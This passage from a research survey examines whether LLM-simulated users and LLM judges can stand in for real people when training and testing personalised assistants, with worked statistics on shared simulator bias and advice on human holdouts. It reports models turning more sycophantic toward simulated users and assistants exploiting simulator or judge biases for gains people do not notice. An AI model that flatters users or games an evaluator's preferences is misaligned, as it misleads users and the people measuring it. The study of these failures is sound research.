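For maths, even the simulator without a profile ranked the nine assistants almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. With the profile it was 0.88, but with only nine assistants that difference means little. Single conversations were much harder to predict. For documents, the simulator's ranking matched people's poorly because people gave seven of the nine assistants almost the same average, between 8.45 and 8.82. The other two, both from Microsoft's small Phi-3 family, got clearly lower marks. The simulator also scored those two lower, so the ordinary correlation, which takes the size of differences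 into account, was 0.93, even though the simulator couldn't order the other seven as people did.

Dou and colleagues took each user's profile from the same human conversation that they then compared with the simulated one. A developer testing a new assistant has no such conversation, so the correlation of 0.77 may be optimistic. But some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation comes from the rating, not the simulated conversation. When GPT-4o rated the human conversations themselves, its ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with people's ratings across the 27 maths groups. People's ratings also vary, and among pairs of workers who had worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, 42% gave ratings more than a point apart. A simulated maths conversation cost about 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a human one, so the simulator is good value for finding out which of several tutors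 is clearly worse.

### People and their simulated twins

Kirk and colleagues ran the most direct test of these three jobs for personalisation, because they repeated their human experiment with a simulated twin of each participant. The 530 participants, from 52 countries, each talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, as released by Meta.
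- Pooled tuning trained this model with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings together.
- Individual tuning trained it on the same ratings with Li and colleagues' method, which learns a short numerical code for each user.
- Personalised prompting gave an untuned Llama model a description of the user, based either on demographics alone or also on a summary of the person's past preferences.

Each participant had four rounds of conversation: one on anything they liked, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote an opening message, picked the best of four models' replies and talked to all four models for at least two minutes. Then they ranked the models and rated them from 0 to 100.

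| Model | Picked after the first reply | Rating compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Individual tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base model | 22.0% | – |
| Personalised prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 |

To act as a participant's simulated twin, GPT-4o received the participant's demographic details, values and own description of how an AI system should behave. In the judging version, GPT-4o read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the models. In the conversation version, it was given only the topic, held its own conversations with the four models and then ranked them. Kirk and colleagues compared 1,855 of these rankings with those of the 497 participants GPT-4o was simulating.

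Estimates of the models' overall strength based on the human rankings correlated with those based on the simulated rankings at 0.99 in the judging version and 0.98 in the conversation version. A high correlation is easy to get with only four models. The two tuned models were also close together and well ahead of the others, so any judge that favoured tuned models would produce one. In a third version, the simulated user began with the participant's real opening message. The correlation was still 0.95, even though this version ranked the base model and personalised prompting in the wrong order.

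Still, the conversation version ranked all the models correctly and got the large gaps between them about right. Each model's strength is an estimate of how often it would come first. The estimates from people ranged from 17% to 31%, and those from simulated users were typically off by about one percentage point. This is a good result for simulated users, and better than is needed to defend them.

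But people, not GPT-4o, provided the labels for the tuned models, so the study tests GPT-4o only as a judge. GPT-4o could still overrate a model trained on GPT-4o's labels, as FSPO was.

### How well did the twins know their people?

To measure agreement on individual rankings, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Four models make six pairs, and if two rankings agree on *C* of these pairs and disagree on *D*, then

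$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{6}$$

Identical rankings score 1, reversed ones −1, and random ones average 0. The average score was 0.22 for the judging version and 0.11 for the conversation version. For comparison, the researchers measured human self-consistency by comparing each participant's ranking with the order implied by their 0-to-100 ratings in the same round, which gave a score of 0.57.

| | Kendall's tau | Favourite model correct |
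|---|---|---|
| Participants' own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, judging version | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, conversation version | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random guess | 0 | 25% |

There is a more revealing comparison than a random guess, which is to ignore the person and give everyone the same ranking. From the human rankings, Kirk and colleagues estimated how often people prefer one model to another. In the overall human order, these probabilities for the six pairs are 0.65, 0.64, 0.59, 0.58, 0.57 and 0.51. If *p* is the probability for a pair, a fixed ranking in that order scores on average

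$$\frac{1}{6}\sum(2p-1)=0.18$$

This is well above the conversation version's 0.11 and not far below the judging version's 0.22. Always naming the individually tuned model as the favourite would be right about 31% of the time, almost as often as the conversation version. GPT-4o's knowledge of a participant's profile therefore added very little to knowing which models people like in general. The comparison puts GPT-4o at a slight disadvantage, because nobody could have known the overall human ranking before running the human experiment.

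Also, 0.57 is a fair target only for the judging version. In the conversation version, GPT-4o ranked conversations that the participant never had, and the participant might have ranked those differently too.

Position bias explains part of the weakness. The four models were shown in random order, so without this bias each position would be ranked best about 25% of the time. People ranked the model shown last as best 28.6% of the time and chose the other positions about equally often. In the judging version, GPT-4o ranked the model shown first as best in 33.8% of cases and the one shown last in 15.0%. In the conversation version, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%, although GPT-4o was instructed not to let the order influence it. Across random orders, the bias largely averages out of the overall ranking but not out of a single person's, which helps to explain how a simulator can get the group's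 ranking right and individuals' rankings wrong.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues describe their prompting method as relatively naive. A newer model, or one trained to imitate particular people, might predict individuals better.

### Individual against pooled tuning

Most of the tuned models' improvement over the base model would please any user, so isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing individual tuning with pooled tuning.

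People hardly noticed the difference between individual and pooled tuning. Kirk and colleagues estimate that individual tuning beats pooled tuning in 51% of rankings, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 53%. Individual tuning was rated 1.5 points higher out of 100, a small but statistically significant difference. Participants would have paid about 10 cents a week more for it, but this difference fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Pooled tuning raised ratings over the base model by three-quarters as much as individual tuning did.

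Length complicates this further, because people tended to pick longer replies. The first replies of both tuned models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model. Individual tuning kept an advantage over the base model after adjustment for length, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that it captures something personal. But a comparison with the base model can't show that, and in the length-adjusted rankings both kinds of tuning had the same odds of coming first, 1.19 times the base model's. The adjustment may also go too far, because people talk longer to models they like.

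The two versions of the simulator used the same GPT-4o with the same profiles but disagreed on whether individual or pooled tuning was better. The version that held its own conversations ranked individual tuning higher, as people did, while the version that read and judged the participants' conversations ranked pooled tuning higher. The judging version isn't clearly wrong, since the human rankings barely establish an order. But a claim about personalisation depends on this comparison, and when the real difference is about one percentage point, a bias of two points in the other direction is enough to reverse the result.

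Individual tuning may help more than this study suggests. Kirk and colleagues point out that pooled tuning can already be partly personal, because people who ask about the same subjects may want similar answers. If the participants asked much the same questions as they had two years earlier, the pooled model may already have learned what they like. Outdated preferences seem less likely to explain the result, since 92% of participants agreed that their old description of what they wanted from AI still applied.

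### Different conversations

When simulated users hold their own conversations, they can also change what the test measures. GPT-5.4 scored the messages of the participants and their twins from 1 to 10 on several traits:

| Trait of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o as the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the assistant and easy agreement | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
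| Volunteering personal views and experiences | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Sounding natural | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Repeating details from their own profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |

The twins also brought up different subjects from the participants. They favoured long-running debates such as remote work and universal basic income. Only the participants raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or events after GPT-4o's training data ended. In every round, the twins' messages were much more alike than the participants', especially on emotional wellbeing, where the participants varied the most.

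In response, the models being tested wrote more specific, more opinionated and somewhat more sycophantic replies to simulated users than to people, meaning that they flattered and agreed too readily. In human conversations, flattery from either side led to more flattery from the other in the next turn, but with simulated users, the models became less sycophantic after the user became more so. Simulated users could therefore mislead a developer about whether a model becomes more sycophantic over a long conversation, even if they rank the models correctly.

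People and simulated users were both more likely to rank a model first if its conversation was longer, more specific or more sycophantic, and to a similar degree. This helps a simulator predict which model people will choose. But a preference for flattery may not be good for people in the long run, and a simulated test that agrees with their immediate choices would have the same weakness.

Studies outside personalisation raise similar concerns about testing agents, which use tools to carry out tasks while a user gives instructions and answers questions. Seshadri and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, question whether simulated users are reliable stand-ins for people. According to Kirk and colleagues, the Sim2Real study by Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users inflate agents' success rates because they are too cooperative and too uniform in style. Such easy users could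 also change the ranking if some agents gain more from them than others. An agent that copes badly with vague or stubborn people probably gains the most, and it could overtake a better one.

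## Does a different simulator at test time break the circle?

A cross-simulator test scores a model with a simulator that wasn't used to train it. For example, researchers train a model on simulator A and then test it with A, B and C. If the model has only learned A's peculiarities, its gain should disappear with B and C. If most of the gain remains, the model has learned something that all three simulators reward, which may be what people want or a bias the simulators share.

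Training on simulated users is much older than today's chatbots. In 2000, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert published a statistical model of human-machine conversations for teaching dialogue systems what to say next. Later research on games showed how much the choice of training partner matters. Agents that train only with each other can settle on private conventions that fail with people, as Suh, Raj and colleagues recount in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. Carroll and colleagues (2019) instead trained an agent to play the cooperative cooking game Overcooked with a model that imitated human players, and the agent could then coordinate with real people.

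### One assistant for each simulator

Suh and colleagues applied this idea to general chat assistants, not personalised ones. Every assistant started from Qwen2.5-3B, and every simulator ran on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Before each practice conversation, the simulator received a short summary, based on the WildChat logs, of what a real user had wanted from a chatbot. It then talked to the assistant for up to five turns.

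Two LLM judges, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.1, read the summary and the conversation and scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average of the two scores was the reward, and training made replies that led to higher rewards more likely. Each assistant went through roughly 100,000 conversations. The judges, the marking instructions and the training algorithm stayed the same throughout, and only the simulator changed:

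- Basic role-play: a language model with instructions to act as a user. This is the most common kind of simulator.
- Role-play with a real opening: the same, except that the first message comes from a real WildChat user.
- Role-play with personas: the same again, with a description that varies between conversations. These personas describe manners, such as impatience or careless typing, and not tastes.
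- Fine-tuned: the same base model after training on the users' side of about 269,000 real WildChat conversations.

The researchers built a fifth simulator for testing only. They fine-tuned it in the same way on a separate set of WildChat conversations, in which people talked to other chatbots.

The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Each column shows one assistant, named after the simulator that trained it, and bold marks the matched tests.

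| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Basic role-play | Real opening | Personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | **88.5** | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | **86.8** | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | **83.8** | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | **82.5** |
| Fine-tuned, test only | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

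Only scores in the same row are directly comparable, because some simulated users are easier to help than others. The untrained assistant scored 68.5 with basic role-play, where the simulated users are cooperative, but 60.9 with the fine-tuned simulator, whose users hold back information and write ambiguous messages.

In the matched tests, the four trained assistants beat the untrained one by 20.0, 23.5, 20.7 and 21.6 points. A research group with only these results would conclude that all four simulators work about equally well, with role-play with a real opening slightly better than the others.

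In the bottom row, the same four assistants gain 11.9, 13.6, 15.7 and 21.7 points. They rank in the same order on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the last reply. Three other language models checked each reply against a list of requirements for that conversation. The untrained assistant met 51.1% of the requirements, and the trained ones met 53.6%, 56.6%, 57.7% and 61.5%. But in each of the top two rows, the assistant trained on that row's simulator ranks higher than it does on WildBench.

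The bottom row is a demanding test for the three assistants trained by role-play. It is easier for the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator, because the two fine-tuned simulators share a base model, a recipe and a data source. That assistant also came first in all three role-play rows, which is more impressive, although its lead with basic role-play was only 0.2 points, within the margin of error.

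Short test conversations can hide the difference between assistants. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator with the one trained on role-play with a real opening. When tested with role-played users, the gap between their scores stayed about the same at all conversation lengths. When tested with users from the fine-tuned simulator, both assistants did worse in longer conversations, but the role-play-trained assistant's score fell faster.

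### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people through Prolific to compare three of the assistants: the untrained one, the one trained on basic role-play and the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator. Each participant received a randomly assigned writing task (a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement) and picked a topic from a list. They also answered a few questions about what they wanted to write, such as who would read it, so that they would have a real aim in mind.

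Each participant then worked with two of the assistants for at least five turns, without knowing which was which. Both replies appeared side by side in random order. The participant chose one and explained why, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants, which gave at least 450 choices per pair.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
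|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Fine-tuned against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned against basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

So the 20-point gain of the assistant trained on basic role-play made no measurable difference to people, though the confidence interval includes a small benefit. On WildBench, this assistant beat the untrained one in 55.4% of comparisons. Participants often liked its complete drafts and tidy structure but found its answers stiff, with too many bullet points. They described the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and more attentive to context, though some found its answers too long.

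The cross-simulator test predicted which of the two trained assistants was better. The matched tests could not do this because both assistants gained almost the same amount in them, 20.0 and 21.6 points.

### Twelve points that people didn't notice

The cross-simulator test was much worse at estimating the size of the gain. With the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained on basic role-play scored 72.9, compared with 60.9 for the untrained one. A research group that saw its gain fall from 20 points to 12 would probably conclude that the role-play simulator had inflated the gain and that 12 points were real. But people preferred this assistant in only 50.6% of comparisons.

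The judges may explain part of this difference. Suh and colleagues report the cross-simulator scores as average test reward, on the same judge scale as in training, and name a separate panel of judges only for WildBench. This suggests that the two training judges, Qwen3-32B and Mistral, also scored the cross-simulator test, but it isn't certain, because elsewhere they write in general terms of using different judges for training and testing. If the judges did stay the same while the simulated user changed, an assistant that had learned to score well with them would have kept that advantage in every row of the table.

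Other parts of the setup also stayed the same. All the simulators ran on the same base model, and Qwen3-32B both wrote the summaries of what each user wanted and served as one of the two judges.

Some of the 12-point gain may still be real. The simulated conversations covered everything WildChat users ask about, including code and mathematics, while the participants only did writing tasks. The two results are also in different units, and a score difference can't be converted into a win rate without knowing how much scores vary. The researchers could partly resolve this with little extra work by having the WildBench judges score the same simulated conversations. If the gain shrank, the likely reason would be the training judges' preferences.

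### When two simulators share their errors

Changing the simulator removes only the errors that the two simulators don't share. In the earlier example, simulator A picks the best of 16 answers, and its score is the value *v* plus a bias *b*ᴬ. The value and the bias are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The selected answer gains 2.50 in A's score, of which 1.25 is real and 1.25 is bias.

Now a second simulator B, whose scores contain a bias *b*ᴮ of the same size, scores the selected answer. Let *r* be the correlation between the two biases. If *r* is 0, A's choice has no effect on *b*ᴮ, and B reports the true gain of 1.25. Otherwise B repeats a share *r* of A's bias on average:

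$$\text{gain measured by B} = 1.25 + r \times 1.25 = 1.25\,(1+r)$$

| Correlation of the two biases | Gain measured by A | Gain measured by B | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 2.50 | 1.62 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.50 | 2.37 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.6, B measures a gain of 2.0. The research group would still measure 80% of its original gain after changing simulators, although only 50% of the original gain is real.

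Testing with more simulators doesn't solve this. Each simulator's bias can be split into a common part *c* and a part of its own:

$$s_A = v + c + d_A \qquad s_B = v + c + d_B$$

Comparing A with B, C and D can reveal *d*, because they differ in it, but can't separate *v* from *c*, since both raise every simulator's score in the same way. If all the correlations are 0.6, the average gain will be 2.0 with each of B, C, D and a hundred other simulators.

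Training on many simulators helps a little more. If researchers average the scores of very many simulators, the individual parts of their errors cancel and only the shared part, *c*, remains, with a variance of 0.6. Choosing the best of 16 answers by this average gives the person a gain of 1.40 instead of 1.25, but a new simulator from outside the group would measure the gain as 2.23.

The result can be worse if both simulators reward something that people dislike. In one row of the earlier table, bias has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.5 with value, which gives a simulated gain of 3.06 and a real gain of zero. If B has the same faults and *r* is 0.6, the gain measured with B is 1.43. The assistant trained on basic role-play shows a similar pattern, with a large gain in the matched test, a smaller one with another simulator and none that people noticed, though the cause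 may be different.

To estimate *r*, researchers need people's ratings of the same answers. They subtract the person's rating from each simulator's score and correlate the differences. But people's ratings contain random error, and subtracting the same rating from both scores puts the same error into both differences, which makes the simulators' biases look more alike than they are. Using a separate rating from the same person for each simulator avoids this.

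### How different is a different simulator?

In one case from Suh and colleagues' results, a test simulator closely related to the training simulator gave the wrong answer. They trained another assistant without any simulated user, by having it write the next reply in real WildChat conversations and having the same two judges score each reply. On WildBench, this assistant beat the one trained on role-play with personas in 57.9% of comparisons. It also scored higher with the fine-tuned simulator used only for testing, by 80.9 to 76.8.

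With the simulator that role-played from a real opening, the order reversed. The persona-trained assistant scored 86.3, and the one trained on real conversations scored 85.3. But this simulator ran on the same model as the persona simulator with nearly the same instructions, which were identical for some of the persona simulator's conversations, so the test was only nominally cross-simulator for the persona-trained assistant. WildBench favours the assistant trained on real conversations because it uses the same format, but the 4.1-point difference with the fine-tuned simulator doesn't depend on that format.

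Using another company's model as the test simulator seems like a bigger change. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) directly compares simulated users with real people, though for agents that carry out tasks and not for personalised models. An agent based on GPT-5.5 did the tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to help a customer. It succeeded with 63.6% of real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer.

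The three models come from different companies, yet their results lie within two points of one another and about 20 points above the result with people. Checking one model against another would therefore not reveal the error. If the error raised every agent's score equally, it would cancel when agents were compared, so these results don't prove that the three models would exaggerate the same gains. They do show that choosing models from different providers doesn't make their errors independent. This is probably because all three are trained to be helpful assistants, so they play unusually clear and cooperative customers.

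Some models err in the other direction. The agent's success rate was 14.9 points lower with Qwen3.5-9B as the customer than with people, and 16.0 points lower with Qwen3.5-4B. If two simulators disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but both could still be wrong if they agree. Language models agreed with each other more than with people in Zhang, Liu and August's study, and this tendency makes a good cross-simulator result less convincing.

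Phan and colleagues also ran one of the broadest cross-simulator tests. They trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS, a simulator they had trained on human conversations. They then tested both agents with nine other simulated users in eight environments, three of which were new to the agents. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5.

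If the nine test simulators were independent and the two agents equally good, the chance of all nine favouring the same agent would be 1 in 256. But the simulators may not be independent, since five are general-purpose models, including four from leading American companies, and the other four are published user simulators. The result is still good evidence that the benefit of MIMESIS isn't limited to one test simulator. Because all nine are language models, it can't show how much of the benefit would carry over to real users.

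The training and test simulators may also differ only in size. In a side experiment in *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with either gpt-oss-20b or the larger gpt-oss-120b as the simulated user. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with the simulator it was trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed. Three runs of a single configuration elsewhere in the study differed by up to 6.1 points, so the 3.9-point difference could easily be noise, and the reversal may be too. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether agents do better with the simulator they were trained with.

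### Changing the answer key or the judge

Some researchers keep the simulated users and change the model that determines what counts as correct. *PowerLens* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for a personalised system that adjusts 18 settings on an Android phone, such as brightness and volume, to save battery without annoying the owner. When an owner changes a setting back, the system treats this as evidence of the owner's preferences.

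Gemini 2.5 Flash runs PowerLens, but GPT-5.4 wrote the answer key, which lists the settings each of five synthetic users would want. Feng and colleagues excluded GPT-5.4 from the eight models they considered for running the system. They also didn't ask GPT-5.4 to save power, so that the key wouldn't favour the system's goal. These sensible precautions remove a shared model and a shared objective.

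The five user profiles are still on both sides. The "Student", for instance, accepts most power savings. This profile determines which settings the simulated owner changes back during a week of training, and it also tells GPT-5.4 what the Student wants in the test. PowerLens matched the key with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 71.4% when it had no memory of the user. The 10-point difference shows that the system can work out a profile from the owner's corrections. Whether real owners are as consistent as their profiles is a separate matter. Even the "user experience score" of 4.3 out of 5 is a formula based on the key. (Feng and colleagues also mention a user study in everyday conditions, but these benchmark figures don't come from it.)

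They used synthetic users because real ones would take too long to specify their preferences. At their estimate of 15 minutes for each combination of task and battery level, one person would need 36 hours. They report 180 hours per profile, but that seems to be the total for all five profiles. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the key for seven app categories, not all 48 tasks. At the same rate, a real owner could have done that in a little over five hours.

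*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does not use an LLM judge. It trains agents on tasks that end in a change to a database, such as a payment. The researchers argue that an LLM judge may reward an agent for a convincing conversation even if the agent never makes the right change, so their reward depends on whether the final database exactly matches the correct one. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that also checks the database, training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 40.7% to 79.5%.

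τ²-bench scores an agent by checking the database, so the agent can't improve its score by writing in a style that a judge likes. But the simulated customer is still a language model, and it can bias the score by making the task easier, as Phan and colleagues found.

Bao and colleagues also used checkable results in their main experiment and found no reliable advantage from a matched test. They made "weak" users by replacing about 40% of the sentences in a simulated user's messages with the word "inaudible". They trained agents with either normal or weak users, then tested them with both. The table shows success rates for the larger of their two models.

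| Trained with | τ²-bench, normal users | τ²-bench, weak users | ToolWOZ, normal users | ToolWOZ, weak users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal users | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Weak users | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

With weak users, the agent in the second row is slightly behind on τ²-bench and level on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. It should have been ahead if agents simply adapted to their training users. This may be partly because the weak users had the same goals and knowledge as the normal ones. Leaving out sentences removed information but didn't add a habit for the agent to exploit, and the final score didn't depend on a judge's taste. A matched test therefore inflates a result only if the simulator rewards something it shouldn't.

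In personalisation, that is hard to rule out. A database can show whether an agent booked the right hotel, but not whether a 60-year-old would have preferred the walking group to the weights programme. Somebody has to judge that, and if it isn't the user, the score again reflects the judge's bias.

### Simulators trained on people

Fine-tuning a simulator on what people have written is the most promising of these remedies, because it brings in information from outside the language model. In Suh and colleagues' user study, people preferred the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator, but not the one trained with a simulator that hadn't been fine-tuned. Phan and colleagues also found that simulators trained for the role came closer to people. Every trained simulator put the agent's success rate within 10.3 points of the rate with real users, while every off-the-shelf model was off by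 at least 14.9 points.

Using a more capable model to role-play users didn't have the same effect. When Suh and colleagues ran the persona simulator on the newer Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the assistants trained with it met 57.5% and 59.2% of WildBench's requirements, compared with 57.7% before. Neither change was statistically significant. Fine-tuned simulators did improve with size. Assistants trained with the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements. Apparently, a larger model can learn more from real users' messages, but only writes more fluently if it isn't trained on them.

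Much of the improvement may come from the real data rather than from the simulator. The assistant that learned directly from real conversations, without a simulated user, met 61.0% of WildBench's requirements. It won 49.3% of direct comparisons with the assistant trained on the 14-billion-parameter simulator, which is a tie. The simulator-trained assistant did score 0.9 to 2.2 points higher in the cross-simulator tests, which include whole conversations.

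Researchers also need a way to tell whether a new simulator is good enough. Suh and colleagues compared simulated messages with real ones on nine measures. Similarity of meaning, message length and whether the simulated user stopped at the right time were among the measures that tracked the quality of the resulting assistant, but average word length and capitalisation did not. A simulator can therefore match surface features of people's writing more closely without producing a better assistant.

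Even a good simulator can become less accurate during training. The fine-tuned one learned from people who were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As an assistant changes, it leads conversations into situations those people never faced, where the simulator may respond unrealistically and the assistant may learn to exploit those errors. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulation partway through a real conversation and continuing it for only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But an assistant trained this way may never learn to do things that help only later in a conversation, such as asking a clarifying question. They also suggest occasionally collecting new conversations and retraining the simulator on them, which means recruiting people again.

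A simulator like this one solves only part of the problem for personalisation. It reproduces how WildChat's users generally write, given what they want to do, but it has no information about any particular person's tastes. It also plays only the user, while ordinary LLM judges still score the result. A personalised version would have to learn which answers individual people choose, which requires many choices from each person. Human data may also help less with personas. MIMESIS scored far higher than Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark of simulated conversation (75.1 to 57.4) but lower on role-play (61.1 to 64.6).

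The people whose data trained the simulator can't also provide the final test. Suppose a research group fine-tunes a simulator on the ratings of PRISM's 1,500 participants, uses it to train a personalised model, and then tests the model on the same ratings. The simulator may have memorised some of those choices and passed them on through its labels, so a high score might reflect memory rather than an ability to suit new people. To avoid this, Suh and colleagues put all logged conversations from the same internet address into the same part of the data, so that no address contributed to both training and testing. They recruited people separately for the user study.

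## How should a real-user holdout be built?

A real-user holdout is a group of people, or a set of their recorded judgments, that researchers keep out of training and model selection and use only for the final test. Its main advantage is that a model can't have learned to please these judges. But a holdout can still produce a wrong result if the wrong people judge, if the baseline model is too weak, or if there are too few participants.

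### Who judges

The judge should be the person whose information the model used. Personalisation research often relies instead on third parties who read about a user and choose on that user's behalf. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) tested this approach with survey questions that real people had answered about themselves. Crowdworkers often inferred those answers incorrectly, and language models did about as well. The paper presents this as support for using LLM judges when nobody has asked the users. It also means that an LLM judge can match third-party humans and still be wrong about the user.

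Third-party annotators also find the job tiring. For *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators compared answers to coding questions on seven dimensions, from the viewpoint of a persona that wasn't their own. They called the work "difficult" and "exhaustive", and several said they had skimmed the longest answers. The work was hardest with personalised prompts, because they add requirements and lead to longer replies.

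Researchers normally check the quality of ratings by having several people rate the same item and measuring their agreement. This doesn't work if people judge only their own answers, because each participant reads a different text, as *PREFINE* (2025) points out about stories personalised for each reader. Showing participants a few pairs twice and measuring how often they make the same choice is a reasonable substitute.

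### Recorded choices and new answers

Researchers can test a reward model on people's recorded choices, even if the choices are years old. The model scores the two answers each person saw, and the researchers count how often the chosen answer scores higher. They can repeat this as often as they like for almost nothing.

But a personalised model writes new answers that nobody in the dataset has judged. A reward model trained on the recorded choices could score them, but it would be another simulator, even if a better one than a prompted persona. A claim that people prefer the model's answers therefore needs new judgments from real people.

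Participants should ask at least some of their own questions, and the test should include later turns of a conversation as well as opening messages. In Hong and colleagues' benchmark, model evaluators preferred answers written with the user's profile 50.2% of the time when there was no earlier dialogue, but only 41.2% when there was some, presumably because the dialogue already contained much of what was in the profile. The figures may not hold for people, but a test with only opening questions could make a profile look more useful than it is.

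### The opponent

The personalised model should be compared with a model that has the same starting point, training data and amount of training but no information about the user, so that a win doesn't just reflect better general training. The pooled model in Kirk and colleagues' experiment met this standard.

Researchers should still report answer lengths, and comparing answers of similar length would be better. All but one of the assistants that Hong and colleagues tested wrote shorter answers when they had a profile. The more an assistant shortened its answers, the less the evaluators liked them, with a correlation of 0.96 across assistants.

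This comparison still can't rule out that a profile improves answers simply by giving the model more information, even if it's about the wrong person. The wrong-person control tests this by having the same model answer the same question with another user's information. The participant compares that answer with the one based on their own information, without knowing which is which.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, built a similar control into a method for choosing which of a user's past records to put in a prompt. A record may help because it reveals something about the user, or because it is a good example of the task. To tell these apart, they swap one record for a similar one from another user and leave the rest of the profile alone. The replacement has to match on task, topic, relevance to the question and length, but not on what the other user did. They then compute

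$$\text{specificity}=[\Delta_{\text{own}}]_+-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}[\Delta_{\text{other},k}]_+$$

Here Δ is the gain from adding a record to the profile, measured as the rise in the (log) probability that the model assigns to the user's real output, such as the score the user gave a product. *K* is the number of replacements tried, and the plus sign means negative gains count as zero.

In a test with people, the model can answer each question three times, with the participant's own information, with a stranger's, and with none. Suppose participants prefer the answer that uses their own information to the one that uses none in 60% of cases, and prefer the answer that uses a stranger's information to the one that uses none in 57%. Most of the gain would then come from giving the model any profile at all.

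The comparison should include an answer written without a profile, because a wrong profile can make an answer worse. A vegan would probably choose an answer written for her over one written for a steak lover, but she might have liked a plain answer just as much, so her choice wouldn't show that personalising the answer helped. Liu, Qiu and colleagues therefore give no credit for specificity unless the whole profile does better than no profile.

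Researchers also have to decide how similar the stranger should be to the user. A stranger picked at random will usually differ in age, country and interests, so the model could win by adapting to a broad group the user belongs to. If the stranger has the same age and country and similar interests, a win is much better evidence that the model has learned something specific to the user.

Participants shouldn't know which answer is meant for them. Since 1949, psychologists have repeatedly found that people rate a description more highly if they believe it is personal, even when everybody receives the same text. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) discusses this tendency, the Barnum effect, in relation to AI predictions. Some answers will still be recognisable, such as one that mentions the participant's dog. Kirk and colleagues also asked participants which reply felt most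 personalised, and a question like that shows how often people could guess.

### What to keep sealed

A personalised model needs some information about its test users, so researchers have to split each person's data. They can give the model the person's earlier choices and withhold the later judgments for testing. Splitting by conversation is safer than splitting by individual choice, because two choices from one conversation may reflect the same temporary need.

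FSPO allows a stricter test than individual tuning because researchers can test it on people who contributed nothing to training. Individual tuning has to train on the test users' old ratings, so researchers can hold out only their new judgments. A good result for individual tuning therefore supports a claim about existing users but not about new ones.

Test prompts also need to be kept from the engineers who write the model's instructions. An engineer who has read the prompts may write instructions that fit them particularly well. Having participants write their own questions during the test avoids this.

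Test results are probably the part of a holdout that leaks most easily into model development. Suppose a research group tests ten versions of a model, each on 200 new judgments, and every version has a true win rate of 50% against its opponent. Each observed win rate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the highest of the ten will average about 55.4%. The winning version needs another test, with people who had no part in choosing it.

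Stopping a study as soon as the result becomes significant causes a similar problem. Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the data did not influence when the study ended. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out that they generally lose their stated reliability when this assumption fails, and recommends confidence sequences, which remain valid however often researchers check the results. Fixing the number of participants beforehand is simpler.

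### Existing human data

Researchers who can't recruit people may be able to use public data. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonalRewardBench, which selects data from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. Community Alignment, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), is the largest of the three datasets.

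| | PRISM | PersonalRewardBench | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 854 | 3,603 |
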